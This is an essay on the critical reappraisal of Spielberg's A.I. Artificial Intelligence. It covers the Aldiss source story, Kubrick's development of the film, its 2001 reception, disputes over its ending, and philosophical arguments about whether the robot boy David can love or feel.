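# The critical reappraisal of Spielberg's A.I. Artificial Intelligence

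## The film, its origins and its reception in 2001

*A.I. Artificial Intelligence* is an American science fiction film about a robot boy built to love. Steven Spielberg wrote and directed it, and it opened on June 29, 2001. Stanley Kubrick, the director of *2001: A Space Odyssey*, had worked on the project on and off for most of two decades, and Spielberg took it over after Kubrick died in 1999. The film is based on a very short story by the British writer Brian Aldiss.

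Critics disagreed about the film when it came out, and many disliked the ending. Some later wrote that they had changed their minds. Then, after people began using chatbots as friends and partners, another group of writers called the film prescient. Accounts of this reappraisal tend to conflate three questions: whether the ending is sentimental, whether a machine programmed to love does love, and whether the film foresaw anything. A critic can change position on the first without having a view on the other two. These accounts also usually start from the claim that reviewers rejected the film in 2001, which is only partly right.

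### The plot

The film is set in the twenty-second century, after rising seas have drowned the coastal cities. The human population is shrinking, and robots fill many of its roles. In the film, robots are called "mechas" and humans "orga". A company named Cybertronics gives a prototype robot child, David, to an employee, Henry Swinton, and his wife Monica, whose own son Martin is in suspended animation with a rare disease. An imprinting procedure can fix David's love on one person. *Mechanically Inclined*, a review in the Los Angeles Times, explained that imprinting is irreversible and that parents who tire of David cannot exchange or resell him, only have him destroyed. Monica imprints him on herself anyway. Martin then recovers, comes home and goads David into cutting off a lock of Monica's hair while she sleeps, and the scissors hit her eye. At a pool party, a boy pokes David with a knife,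 which triggers his self-protection programming. David grabs Martin, and both fall into the water. Henry wants David sent back to be destroyed, but Monica cannot do it and abandons him in a forest with Teddy, a robot bear.

David remembers the story of Pinocchio and decides that the Blue Fairy will make him a real boy, so that Monica could love him. Captors take him to the Flesh Fair, a travelling show where crowds watch discarded mechas being destroyed. When he begs for his life, the audience revolts and he escapes. Gigolo Joe, a mecha prostitute on the run from a false murder charge, goes with him to Dr. Know, a paid holographic answer service, which directs them to flooded Manhattan. There David finds his maker, Professor Hobby, and copies of himself ready for shipping. He lets himself fall into the sea. Joe pulls him out, but David goes down again in an amphibious aircraft, finds a statue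 of the Blue Fairy in a sunken Coney Island attraction, and keeps asking it to make him real until his power runs out. Two thousand years later, when humans are gone, slender mechas descended from the robots of David's time wake him and give him one day with a re-created Monica.

### What Aldiss wrote and what the film added

Very little of that plot is in Aldiss (1969), *Supertoys Last All Summer Long*, which first appeared in *Harper's Bazaar*. The story covers a single day. Three-quarters of an overcrowded world is starving, and the Swintons live in a windowless apartment, surrounded by a projected garden where it is always summer. Monica "had tried to love" David, who seems to be three years old. He hides from her and writes her dozens of letters in crayon but finishes none. He asks his talking bear how to tell what is real, and the bear runs through the options on its small computer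 and suggests that real things are good. Meanwhile, Henry launches a synthetic serving-man at a company lunch and promises the guests that later models will banish personal isolation forever.

Monica finds the letters and bursts out crying. But when Henry gets home she is radiant, because the afternoon post has brought news from the Ministry of Population that they have won the week's parenthood lottery and may conceive a child. Henry asks whether David is malfunctioning only after this news, as the couple wonder what to do about him. Monica thinks he may have to go back to the factory. David goes indoors with a rose that reminds him of his mother.

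Salon (2001) described the story as 2,000 words long and compared its final disclosure to an O. Henry twist. Aldiss's readers take David's longing for a child's until they learn that a factory made him, whereas the film's viewers know from the start and must decide what to make of his longing. The film therefore could not end with the same revelation. It kept the unhappy mother, the bear and the human child who displaces David, but replaced the story's lottery with a son's recovery. It added imprinting, the abandonment, the Pinocchio quest, the journey through the world of the mechas and the far future.

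### Kubrick's attempts

Accounts of when Kubrick began work on the film differ by as much as a decade. Some say he bought the rights in the early 1970s, which is hard to reconcile with Aldiss's recollections. According to The Independent, the two men met because Aldiss had suggested, in the small print of a 1973 survey of science fiction, that Kubrick was the great science fiction writer of the age. Kubrick read the remark at a railway bookstand and telephoned him. In *A script odyssey*, a memoir for the Mail & Guardian, Aldiss (1999) recalls that Kubrick was elusive while filming *The Shining*, wrote to him again in August 1982 and made his offer for the story then. The letter mentions an earlier lunch at which they mostly discussed *Star Wars*, so even that lunch cannot have been before 1977. *What's Past is Prologue*, Hooley's essay on the story, also dates the sale to 1982 but says Kubrick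 was working on the idea well before then. The Bodleian Libraries' file *Super-Toys Last All Summer Long (filmed as A.I.), 1976-2008*, which includes letters between the two men, starts in 1976. Most likely, they were talking from the mid-1970s and Kubrick bought the rights in 1982.

Estimates of how long Kubrick worked on the film also vary. Krämer (2015), in *Adaptation as exploration*, credits him with almost fifteen years of work, while Ian Watson, one of the writers Kubrick hired, describes almost two decades of intermittent obsession in *Plumbing Stanley Kubrick*.

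The Ringer's *From Kubrick to Spielberg*, published for the film's twentieth anniversary, is the fullest history and counts at least five writers. Kubrick began with Aldiss, to whom he was already describing the film as a Pinocchio allegory with a Blue Fairy, but the talks petered out. In 1988 Kubrick read *Mind Children*, a book on artificial intelligence by the roboticist Hans Moravec, and rehired Aldiss to work on a story set after global warming, with a skid row for worn-out robots that they called Tin City. He abruptly abandoned that idea and then let Aldiss go. Bob Shaw, a Northern Irish novelist, lasted six weeks. Watson stayed longest, from May 1990 to January 1991, faxing scenes at noon and discussing them by telephone in the evening. He invented the gigolo character and finished with a 90-page treatment that already contained the film's last act. Arthur C. Clarke, who had written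 *2001* with Kubrick, sent in a treatment in 1992, but Kubrick hated it and asked him to tear it up. In the mid-1990s Kubrick hired the novelist Sara Maitland, who had never seen one of his films, because he wanted the story to feel like myth.

The script was only part of what kept Kubrick from making the film. He did not believe that a child actor could convincingly play David, and he thought computer animation was too crude to replace one. He changed his mind about the technology after seeing the dinosaurs in Spielberg's *Jurassic Park*, and in November 1993 Warner Bros. announced *A.I.* as his next picture. The effects artist Chris Cunningham then spent a year on a single robot head. The team also built a boy with a movable rubber face, which the producer Jan Harlan, Kubrick's brother-in-law, remembered as a total failure that looked awful. Using a real boy was also difficult because Kubrick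 worked slowly and the boy would grow during filming. Kubrick set the film aside in 1995 and made *Eyes Wide Shut* instead. Harlan told The Ringer that one reason was that it was "too much hassle to hurry since the boy will change."

Spielberg had known the story since 1984. He and Kubrick talked every few weeks, often at great length, and debated which of them should direct it. Spielberg had a fax machine installed in a closet at home so that Kubrick's pages would not pass through the office. Harlan insists that Kubrick thought Spielberg the better choice. Bonnie Curtis, one of the film's producers, suspects that Kubrick, who had never had a huge hit, also saw this as his chance for one. Kubrick died on March 7, 1999. At about the same time, Tom Cruise's schedule delayed *Minority Report*, which Spielberg had been preparing, and left a gap in Spielberg's own schedule. He wrote the screenplay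 himself from the 90-page treatment, in what Curtis recalls as a couple of weeks. The effects designer Stan Winston offered to build a robot David, but the idea never got past sketches, because Spielberg had found Haley Joel Osment, the eleven-year-old star of *The Sixth Sense*. Osment and his father decided that David should never blink. Spielberg worked fast enough to shoot the film before Osment outgrew the part.

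### The reception

*A.I.* cost between $90 million and $100 million. It opened at number one in the United States and Canada with $29.35 million, more than a third of the roughly $79 million it eventually made there, which suggests that word of mouth did not help. Opening-night audiences polled by the firm CinemaScore gave it an average grade of C+ on a scale from A+ to F. The film did much better abroad, so any claim that audiences rejected it can only apply to American ones. It made about $78 million in Japan, roughly as much as in all of North America, and $236 million worldwide.

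Metacritic, which converts reviews into scores and takes a weighted average, gives the film 65 out of 100 based on 32 critics, a score it labels "generally favorable". Of the two familiar measures of critical opinion, it is the better guide to 2001 because it draws on a small group of established publications, which usually review a film when it opens.

The film's 76% score on Rotten Tomatoes, based on about 200 reviews, does not show that critics liked it from the start, because the site keeps adding reviews. Its sample for *A.I.* includes a review from The Times of London dated July 2023 and one from the website Loud and Clear dated May 2026, which praises the film for depicting "humanity's fears in the digital age". Such reviews belong to the reappraisal, so a score that includes them cannot be a baseline for measuring it. Removing the later reviews by date would be difficult, since two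 newspaper reviews dated April 30, 2024 may well date from the original release and have been uploaded late. The percentage also counts only how many reviews were favourable on balance. The average rating is 6.6 out of 10, which is close to Metacritic's figure and much less favourable than 76% sounds.

Even ratings from the time may slightly overstate how much critics liked the film. Kane (2001), who wrote a column about film critics for the website Film Threat, compared ten reviews three weeks after the film opened and complained that the critics' ratings were kinder than what they had written.

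Mick LaSalle wrote the best-known attack on the film in the *San Francisco Chronicle*. He said it "exhibits all its creators' bad traits and none of the good", combining Kubrick's meandering slowness with what he called Spielberg's "fuzzy, cuddly mindlessness". The Ringer quotes the passage, including its last line, "It's a coupling from hell." Summaries of the review often add that LaSalle mistook the future mechas for aliens and compared Gigolo Joe to Jar Jar Binks, the comic sidekick in *Star Wars*, but these claims failed verification, so it is safer not to count them against him. The Austin Chronicle's reviewer, writing as a disappointed admirer of Kubrick, also panned the film, calling it a "muddled, messy disaster".

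David Denby's review in *The New Yorker* was mixed, though he is often grouped with the film's detractors. Christianity Today's *Hot from the Oven*, a round-up of reviews from July 2001, quotes him calling the film "a ponderous, death-of-the-world fantasy" that leaves the audience with "nothing but an Oedipal robot". But he also wrote that it was "made by an artist", a phrase Rosenbaum (2001) quoted in his own four-star review, *The Best of Both Worlds*. Lisa Schwarzbaum of *Entertainment Weekly* saw many of the same things, including the Oedipal theme, and loved them. She described the film as "a clash of the titans, a jumble, an oedipal drama, a carny act" and wanted to see it again.

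Most reviewers stood somewhere between these positions. Christianity Today observed at the time that only a few in the mainstream press felt strongly enough to endorse or condemn the film entirely. The Seattle Times' *Human touch* (2001) gave it three and a half stars but admitted some frustration. Roger Ebert of the *Chicago Sun-Times* gave it three out of four and found it "wonderful and maddening". Charles Taylor of Salon thought that Spielberg had sacrificed coherence to a heartrending finale, but called the film the kind of screw-up "you get only from a master filmmaker". The religious press was harsher, though its critics disagreed about what was wrong. One found the film dark, cold and full of despair, while another found it maudlin. A third, David Bruce of the website Hollywood Jesus, went through it chapter by chapter and interpreted the mechas as the people whom a society throws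 away.

Reviews in 2001 were mixed, leaning towards favourable. LaSalle, *The Austin Chronicle* and several religious reviewers were hostile, but Denby was not, and nor certainly was the large middle group of critics, who typically admired most of the film and then objected to its ending. Much of the disagreement was therefore within individual reviews rather than between opposing groups of critics. This makes the later changes of mind smaller than they can sound, since a critic like Ebert had already given the film three stars.

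## Whether the ending is sentimental

Many reviewers objected to the film's ending, which lasts about twenty minutes. It starts with David under the sea, asking a statue to make him real, and some reviewers thought the film should have stopped there. Their complaint usually combined three claims: that the ending is comforting, that Spielberg added it to a darker design of Kubrick's, and that it depends on aliens and an arbitrary rule.

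### The last act

Two thousand years later, ice has buried Manhattan. Tall, slender beings find the aircraft, then thaw and revive David and Teddy. They read David's memories, passing them to one another as moving pictures, and use them to rebuild the Swintons' house around him. There, in the shape of the Blue Fairy, they tell him that she cannot make him a real boy. But the beings can bring back a dead person from a physical remnant, and Teddy has kept the lock of Monica's hair that David cut. She would live for a single day, and no one could ever bring her back again.

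David wants it done anyway. Monica wakes in the rebuilt house, fond of him and rather confused. They play hide-and-seek, he draws his adventures for her, and she gives him a bath and a birthday party. The narrator calls it the happiest day of David's life and remarks that Henry and Martin were not there. In the evening she tells him that she has always loved him, and he tucks her in. He lies down next to her and closes his eyes while Teddy looks on. David has never been able to sleep, but the narrator says that he now falls asleep and goes to the place "where dreams are born."

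### A comforting ending?

Told like that, the ending is happy, since David gets the one thing he wanted. Ebert, quoted in Christianity Today at the time, called the conclusion "too facile and sentimental, given what has gone before", although he later changed his mind. Kevin Maynard of the website Mr. Showbiz thought that a "sappy epilogue" weakened the nightmarish underwater voyage before it. Slant Magazine's reviewer argued that the film should have stopped at Coney Island. The reviewer found that scene as open and mysterious as *2001*, and complained that Spielberg then added codas until David had a closure that was only "sappy wish-fulfillment".

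Critics addressed this question within weeks of the film's release. Michael Wilmington of the *Chicago Tribune* granted that the ending was the sweetest of any Kubrick film but also thought it the bleakest of any Spielberg film, "chilling, almost annihilating". A. O. Scott of *The New York Times* thought Spielberg had risked absurdity to reach the sublime. He also thought Spielberg had found the moral that fairy tales leave unspoken, "To be real is to be mortal", which would mean that David gets his wish to be human by dying.

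Rosenbaum gave the most detailed version. He wrote that the ending feels like "typical Spielberg goo" while it plays and turns grim only when the viewer thinks about it. In his reading, all that remains of humanity is a robot boy in bed with a copy of his adoptive mother. Monica once programmed David to love her, and now the beings give him a Monica corrected to suit his cravings, who will love him back. Rosenbaum called this the film's most sentimental moment but doubted that it involved any real people.

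Spielberg leaves David's fate open, and critics who find the ending bleak disagree about it. Rosenbaum allowed that David might shut down along with Monica, or might outlive her and only be able to look back on that one day. SF Encyclopedia's *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* describes the two dying together, "locked into their mutual bondage". In *Spielberg and Kubrick's Sensibilities Horribly and Beautifully Merge in This Sci-Fi Masterpiece*, Grebey (2026) imagines an unageing child who stays in a replica of his old home for eternity. Ian Watson, who wrote the scenes, also believes that David survives. He told Eckleburg in 2010 that the ending was "very bleak" and that David would be "Alone-ever-after".

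The bleak reading refutes the claim that the ending is happy, but it is a weaker answer to the claim that the ending is sentimental, because sad scenes can be sentimental too, as deathbeds in Victorian novels often are. Christianity Today's columnist agreed with Wilmington that the ending was chilling but still disliked it, complaining that Spielberg turned up the music, moved in on tearful faces and worked hard to make the audience smile. This objection is to how Spielberg films David's fate, so the grimness of that fate does not answer it.

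Even Rosenbaum, who admired the film, accepted part of this. He thought Spielberg told the story so fluidly that viewers keep forgetting its cruelty. He also intensely disliked the speech in which the beings praise human genius and conclude that humans must be the key to existence, because most of the film suggests the opposite. The same speech made the columnist feel sick. Robbie Collin defended it in *The Telegraph* in 2014, and the blog round-up *Artificial Intelligence* reprinted his defence two years later. He argued that the beings regard humans with the awe that humans reserve for gods, and that the whole film may be their creation myth. This makes it believable that the beings would give such a speech, but it does not show that Spielberg expected the audience to doubt what they say.

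The round-up also quotes Jesse Hassenger of The A.V. Club, who responded to the wish for an underwater ending. He thought leaving David at the bottom of the sea would have been a neat, bleak kiss-off. He argued that by staying with David through the centuries of waiting, Spielberg keeps to a robot's point of view and finds the darkness in what David wants. This is probably the best of the defences because it accepts that the ending is sweet. The day is sweet because David's idea of happiness is a small child's, and after two thousand years it is disturbing that he still wants nothing else.

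### Kubrick's ending or Spielberg's?

Kubrick intended David to be rescued from under water, though many people believe that Spielberg, being softer, added the rescue. Watson told Eckleburg that the final twenty minutes were "exactly what I wrote for Stanley and exactly what he wanted", though on another occasion he called them "pretty close". Spielberg gave the same account to reporters in Seattle in 2002, and the critic Joe Leydon published it in Moving Picture Show's *Steven Spielberg & Tom Cruise* (2002). Spielberg complained that most critics had mixed up the two directors. He said that the teddy bear, the long opening in the house and "the whole last 20 minutes" were Kubrick's, while the dark middle of the film, with the Flesh Fair, was his own.

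Both men had an interest in saying this, since Watson was defending his own scenes and Spielberg was answering bad reviews. Spielberg was also not entirely right about the Flesh Fair. In a 2012 postscript to his memoir, Watson writes that he too had thought Spielberg invented it, until an editor preparing a book about the project told him that Watson himself had written several versions. Kubrick had rejected them, and Spielberg put the Flesh Fair back after going through the old drafts.

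Two statements made before the film's release, though, support attributing the ending to Kubrick. Spielberg told ABC News, before any reviewer had blamed him for the last act, that Kubrick would probably have told much the same story, since the screenplay followed Kubrick's treatment. *Stanley Kubrick's A.I. film and my Mind Children book* (Moravec, 2001), posted four days before the release, traces the resurrection of a human by advanced robots to Moravec's own book, which Kubrick had given to his writers.

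The earliest and most useful evidence is *My year with Stanley*, a memoir Maitland published just after Kubrick's death. She describes a story that spanned at least three millennia. When she asked Kubrick how he imagined robots would look in a few thousand years, he answered, "However I make them look in this film." The far future was therefore still part of the plan when she worked on the story in 1995, and she published this account before Spielberg wrote his screenplay.

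Maitland's memoir also contains a reason for doubt. She found the project "enormous, unwieldy, unfocused" and was not sure anyone could have made it, because Kubrick had played with it for so long that it had to be perfect. He had evidently not solved all its problems. But she was writing about the whole project and did not single out the ending.

In Sweet's *Brian Aldiss*, an interview for The Independent, Aldiss said after a London preview in September 2001 that Spielberg had "put a bit of sugar into Kubrick's wine". Like Maitland, Aldiss was talking about the whole film. Kubrick was partly responsible for its sentimentality, since Sweet also reports that he had wanted a sentimental epic in the style of *E.T.*, Spielberg's film about a boy and a stranded alien. Aldiss thought the Blue Fairy was a backward-looking idea and said that this was why he and Kubrick parted. He would have preferred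 "some gloomy French director" to film his stories as they were.

Kubrick gave Watson similar instructions when he ordered the 90-page version, telling him that he hoped there was some emotion in it. Rosenbaum (2024) writes in *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* that Kubrick proposed Spielberg as director partly because Spielberg could handle certain kinds of emotion.

The ending is not good simply because Kubrick conceived it. He was capable of having a sentimental idea, and critics who found the scenes mawkish in 2001 have no reason to change their minds after learning that the idea was his. The evidence rules out only one explanation of what went wrong, that Spielberg imposed his own sentimentality on Kubrick's film. It also does not make Kubrick responsible for the execution. The Christianity Today columnist objected to the score, close-ups and performances, none of which exist in a treatment.

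Grebey quotes Spielberg as saying that people assume the ending is "how I wrecked Stanley's movie", but reports that he would have chosen the same ending without Kubrick. *The Post-Kubrickian*, an archival study that aims to dispel myths about the "supposedly sentimental ending", accepts that Kubrick's voice is hard to single out because so many people worked on the project with him. In *Films of the Decade*, Rosenbaum thinks it futile to treat the film as simply Spielberg's or Kubrick's.

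### The beings and the one-day rule

The beings at the end of the film are, as Watson confirms, descendants of the earlier mechas, one of which remarks that humans made its kind "too smart, too soon, and too many". The Slant reviewer took them for aliens and complained of "an alien visit", and a Gizmodo reviewer still called them aliens in 2025. The mistake matters because aliens would have no connection to the earlier story and could only be there to rescue the plot. The future mechas have a reason to care about David, because he knew living humans and they have lost the makers they revere, much as he has lost Monica.

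Spielberg is partly to blame for the confusion. He had already made two famous films about friendly aliens. Even Rosenbaum thought these beings looked like the ones in *Close Encounters of the Third Kind*, and he could say only that they seemed either to combine orga and mecha or to make the distinction irrelevant.

The complaint about the one-day rule is fairer. A lock of hair might supply the genes for a copy of Monica, but not her memory of David. The beings also need some way of reaching into the past, which Grebey summarises as a mastery of timelines. For some reason it works only once per person and lasts until that person falls asleep, and nothing earlier in the film prepares the audience for this. A short note at Monash University passes over the film's "dodgy space-time issues", and Rosenbaum thought that Spielberg had made the plot of the final sequence "somewhat incoherent" to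 present the idyll as cleanly as possible.

Watson's remark that Kubrick wanted a scientific fairy tale suggests a defence of the rule that Monica can return for only one day. Readers accept unexplained conditions in fairy tales, such as Cinderella's midnight deadline. But the future mechas explain their rule at some length in terms of physics, which invites viewers to question it. This is awkward for those who defend the ending as bleak, because much of the tragedy depends on this rule, the least convincing in the film. If Monica could stay, or come back the following week, the ending would be nearly as happy as its detractors say.

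### Kermode's apology and the rankings

Mark Kermode, one of Britain's best-known film critics, was among those who attacked the film in 2001. According to WhatCulture's *10 Times Film Critics Actually Changed Their Mind*, he apologised to Spielberg while interviewing him about *Lincoln* (2012). Far Out's *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* quotes his account for the BBC. Other people had told him to go back to the film, and he was "amazed by how much the film really works", which brought him to tears. He now considered it Spielberg's "enduring masterpiece" and said of his original verdict, "I got it completely wrong."

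Kermode's apology dates from early 2013, and Tim Aldiss, the writer's son, had welcomed it on the family's website by February 22. ChatGPT, the best-known chatbot built on a large language model, was released more than nine years later, so such chatbots cannot have influenced Kermode. His stated reasons concern how well the film works, not whether it predicted anything.

He also joined existing admirers of the film. Reichert (2010), in *The Human Kind*, wrote about it after contributors to the magazine Reverse Shot had voted it the sixth-best film of the decade. Not all later comment was favorable, however. In *Dept. of Lasting Regret*, staff at the Seattle newspaper The Stranger jokingly apologized for their colleague Sean Nelson's admiring review, which had led several of them to see the film more than two years earlier.

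The film has since done respectably in rankings of the century's best. It came 83rd in a BBC poll of 177 critics in 2016. In 2025 *Rolling Stone* ranked it 61st, while readers of *The New York Times* voted it 258th. These positions do not show a trend, because different people chose the films under different rules. Polls of favourites also suit a divisive film, since they don't register how many people dislike it. Its much lower rank among readers suggests that its strongest support still comes from critics, which is consistent with the C+ it received from opening-night audiences.

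## Whether a machine programmed to love does love

In the film's first scene, Professor Hobby shows his staff at Cybertronics what current robots can do. He stabs a mecha named Sheila in the hand and asks how that made her feel. She replies that he hurt her hand, not her feelings. She describes love as widening her eyes a little, quickening her breathing and warming her skin. Hobby proposes to build a child that will "genuinely love" its parents. A colleague asks, if a robot could love a person, "what responsibility does that person hold toward that mecha in return?" Hobby answers that God created Adam to love him. Christianity Today's *A.I.: Artificial Intelligence Directed by Steven Spielberg* treats this answer as dismissing the colleague, since it leaves open whether any creator, including God, owes its creations anything.

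The colleague's question is conditional, so it raises two questions: whether David loves, and what would follow if he did. *Human, mecha, supermecha and David*, an essay by an academic philosopher in Bright Lights Film Journal, finds both in the film. In its reading, some scenes cast doubt on David's love, while others assume it in order to explore what humans are able to love. Ebert's answer in 2001 was that nobody owes David anything because he does not love, which leaves open what would follow if he did. The film's advertising tagline, "His love is real but he is not," made the opposite claim about whether David loves.

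### Imprinting

When Henry brings David home, David has no particular attachment to Monica and calls her by her first name. She imprints him by reading him a list of seven unrelated words. Rosenbaum noticed that she also says her own name twice and never says Henry's. David then calls her Mommy, and his love for her is permanent.

In *A.I.: Artificial Intelligence as Philosophy*, a 2023 handbook chapter, Gamez traces the word "imprinting" to Konrad Lorenz, who in 1937 described how newly hatched geese follow the first moving object they see. This is normally their mother, but it can be a person or a football. After a short period the bird can no longer change its attachment. Cybertronics has copied both the arbitrary trigger and the permanent attachment.

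The permanence of David's attachment to Monica drives the plot. A mecha that only acted lovingly, as Gigolo Joe does with his clients, could go to a new owner, but David cannot. Gamez points out that this suits the manufacturer, which never has to compete with second-hand Davids, but that many owners would abandon their mechas rather than send them to be destroyed. David cannot get over Monica either, so he can only try to become something she would take back.

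In his review *Mecha Love*, Dennis Weiss, a philosopher at York College of Pennsylvania, denied that imprinting could produce love. He argued that people learn to love during a long childhood in which they depend on parents who love them, and that Pinocchio has to develop a good heart before he can become a boy. Hobby wants a perfect child "caught in a freeze frame", whose love is absent one minute and complete the next. Weiss thought this suited Hobby, who wants a son's love without having to love him back.

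The philosopher in Bright Lights Film Journal makes the related argument that nobody can love without first having been loved. Nearly all children have been loved, but David has not, which makes his attachment to Monica hard to distinguish from a fixation. The philosopher concedes that this stretches what one can responsibly read into the film, and also finds the opposite suggestion there, that human love is not so impressive either. At dinner David bursts into a loud, alarming laugh at the way Monica eats her spaghetti, and when Henry and Monica laugh too, they sound no more natural than he does.

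These arguments give good reasons to think that David's love is unlike a child's, but they do not show that he feels nothing. Whether he feels anything matters more for the colleague's question, because a fixation can hurt as much as love can. If David suffers when Monica leaves him in the forest, she has hurt him, whether or not his attachment is love.

### Ebert's two verdicts

Ebert thought there was nobody there to hurt. His 2001 argument went roughly as follows:

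1. David is a machine, and he only seems to love.
2. People are quick to project feelings onto animals, clouds and computer games, and what viewers feel for David is another case of this.
3. So nobody owes David anything, and abandoning him is like junking a computer.
4. So Spielberg made a mistake when he asked viewers to care about David, rather than about the parents who threw him away.

He wrote that the poignant figure in *Pinocchio* is the old woodcarver, not the puppet. He applied this view to David's long wait in front of the Blue Fairy, which did not move him because he saw a program stuck in a loop that needed rebooting. The philosopher writing in *Bright Lights Film Journal* agrees that looping is characteristic of artefacts, since a creature that needs food and rest could not keep it up, but considers David's differences from living things part of the film's design.

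Ebert's argument is weak where it infers that David has no feelings from the fact that viewers project feelings onto him. Ebert's list includes animals, and dogs have feelings even though people also project feelings onto them. Ebert even thought that people who abandon a pet have broken a compact with it. Projection makes a viewer's sympathy poor evidence that David feels, but it is not evidence that he doesn't. Ebert concluded that David doesn't feel because he is a machine, but gave no reason why a machine could not feel.

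The inventor Ray Kurzweil reached the opposite conclusion just as quickly. Associated Press' *The real-life future for A.I. robots* (2001) quotes him as saying David "should be considered a real boy" if he can express love. But Sheila can also produce the expressions of love, and Hobby demonstrates her to show that she feels none.

Rosenbaum accepted that viewers project feelings onto David but did not count this against the film. He thought that people's willingness to treat lifeless matter as alive, and living people as objects, might be the main issue of the modern world. In his reading, viewers feel the same conflict about David that Monica does. If Rosenbaum was right, the projection that Ebert considered a flaw is the film's subject.

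Ebert came part of the way towards this view in 2011, when he wrote about the film again for his "Great Movies" series. He still held that David "does not love and does not feel love; he simply reflects his coding." He now extended this argument to thought, writing that a computer that passes the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in typed conversation, is only passing the test, not thinking. He also quoted his earlier passage on projection and called it true enough as far as David's own story went.

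Ebert changed his view of the film after watching it again, and not because of anything he had learned about machines. He now thought it was about machines that can do nothing except run their programs. He supposed that the future mechas are also programmed to know, love and serve humans, and that with no humans left, they give David his day with Monica to watch him functioning at the top of his ability. On this reading, the ending does not depend on viewers believing that David is happy. Ebert still held that David does not love, but he no longer thought this ruined the ending, which now worked for him.

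Ebert's new reading fits some of David's behaviour badly. Ebert noted that David stays composed when he finds a storeroom full of copies of himself, and concluded that he has no envy, hurt or jealousy. But shortly before this David has smashed another David, whom he saw as a rival for Monica, and soon afterwards he lets himself fall into the sea. Ebert could have attributed these acts to programming too, but programming could equally explain the composure, which would then not be evidence of what David feels.

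Ebert's remaining claim, that machines in general cannot feel, is disputed. Gamez thinks a mecha run by simulated neurons is very unlikely to be conscious in the way a human brain is, but says that only a reliable theory of consciousness could decide the matter. Others are more willing to believe in conscious machines, including the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene, the main advocate of what is probably the leading scientific theory of consciousness. According to Eric Schwitzgebel's *AI and Consciousness*, Dehaene and two colleagues argued in 2017 that a few tweaks could make self-driving cars conscious.

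### If David does feel

Two other writers who responded to the film in 2001 accepted that David has feelings and reached quite different conclusions from Ebert's. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (2001), in *Spielberg's AI*, started with the words "robot" and "programmed". He imagined surgeons replacing a sick person's organs, including parts of the brain, with synthetic ones, while the person stays recognisably the same. Nobody would say a robot had taken the patient's place, so synthetic parts cannot be what makes something a robot in the sense that matters. Programming cannot be either, because human genes give babies the capacity to feel, and babies have no more choice about it than David does.

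If David can feel, neither his materials nor his programming makes his feelings count for less. Harnad concluded that mistreating him is literally racism, which he defined as a readiness to hurt or ignore the feelings of others because of some difference from us. That definition is very broad, but the argument does not depend on it. If David does feel, Ebert's view that nobody owes him anything is wrong.

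The argument does not show that David feels, and Harnad criticized Spielberg for assuming that he does. He thought viewers who accept this assumption learn only that one should not be cruel to people with metal organs. He would have preferred a film about whether David feels or only acts as if he does, and how anyone could tell. Such a film would also have had to show that people face the same question about one another.

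Spielberg gives some attention to whether a machine programmed to love does love. Bright Lights Film Journal points out that Sheila sheds a tear as Hobby opens her face to demonstrate the limits of her kind, and that Teddy, though supposedly a toy, looks after both himself and David. No character explains the tear or Teddy's behavior. Viewers also have reason to be wary of Hobby's assurance that David's love is genuine, because he plans to sell copies of David.

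Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001), in *Spoiler Review of A.I*, accepted that assurance but did not think that David felt as a child does. Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, posted the review to a mailing list two days after the film opened. He thought the designers had given David a few real emotions, each either off or fully on. David laughs very loudly for a few moments and then stops abruptly. At the pool party, fear makes him do the one thing he knows how to do, hide behind Martin, and he keeps hold of him while they both sink to the bottom. When he finally touches the statue of the Blue Fairy and it shatters, he does not react. Yudkowsky admired that scene because he thought David had no emotion for the occasion and a worse film would have invented one.

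Yudkowsky called David "beta software", an unfinished version still in testing, and blamed the people who had released it. They put it in a child's body, chose the emotions that would make humans most attached to it and gave it to a woman whose son had been in suspended animation for five years. After David nearly drowns her son, Martin, she has to choose between endangering her family and giving up David, her other child, to die. Yudkowsky thought the company deserved to be "sued into bankruptcy". In the film, Hobby's colleague asks what responsibility a person has toward a robot that loves them. Yudkowsky put most of the responsibility on the people who made the robot love her. He also asked whether it is moral to create an AI that loves you if it will have to watch you die, a problem David notices within a day of being imprinted.

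Some scenes don't fit this account. Yudkowsky himself thought that the attack on the other David was too complex for such a limited mind, and he could not see why anyone would design David to feel suicidal. He attributed both to faults in the film, but they could also be signs that David has more feelings than his makers intended.

Whether Monica can love David is also uncertain. In a speech quoted by Static Mass, Gigolo Joe tells David that she "loves what you do for her" but cannot love him. The Bright Lights Film Journal philosopher suggests this is because a parent's love depends on the child's being vulnerable and mortal. David does not need to eat or sleep, so meals and bedtimes are games he plays to please her. When he damages himself by eating spinach, she holds his hand while engineers slide circuit boards out of his chest. He cheerfully tells her that it does not hurt, and she is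 briefly thrown before returning to his side. Ebert, who denied that David could love, wrote in 2011 that by activating David to love her, Monica had activated herself to love him. Even if Joe is right, she could still owe David some care, provided he can suffer.

Broderick (2001), writing on the same mailing list as Yudkowsky, thought the robots were only a way of telling a story about people. He added that Aldiss's David really is a robot giving "canned responses" that move the humans around him. Ebert's description therefore suits Aldiss's David better than Spielberg's.

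### The Flesh Fair

After Monica abandons him, David joins a group of scavenging mechas, and hunters take them to the Flesh Fair, where showmen fire mechas out of cannons and dissolve them in acid while the crowd cheers. The host, Lord Johnson-Johnson, puts David and Joe under buckets of acid and invites the spectators to release it by throwing beanbags. He tells them not to be fooled by "the artistry of this creation" and promises that the first strike will expose "the big lie". When a drop of acid falls on David, he screams and begs not to be burned. The crowd protests that mechas do not plead for their lives, and throws the beanbags at Johnson-Johnson instead.

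Johnson-Johnson's speech resembles Ebert's argument: he says that clever engineers have built something that appears to feel, and that the audience should not be fooled. Ebert's premises imply that he is right and that the crowd is projecting feelings onto a machine, although Ebert did not say so and described the destruction of the mechas as grotesque. By Harnad's argument, the whole show is wrong if the mechas can feel, but the argument gives the spectators no way to find out whether they can.

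Yudkowsky thought the crowd's decision was "correct only by coincidence". Viewers know that David's emotions are real because they have heard Hobby describe a new kind of robot mind, but the crowd has not. From what it sees, David could be a more advanced version of the unfeeling mechas. He also doesn't behave like a real child. A boy in that cage would be almost catatonic with fear, or would have been screaming and struggling long before he reached the stage, whereas David's fear starts with the first drop of acid. The crowd is right that he is different, but it would have come to the same conclusion if he felt nothing.

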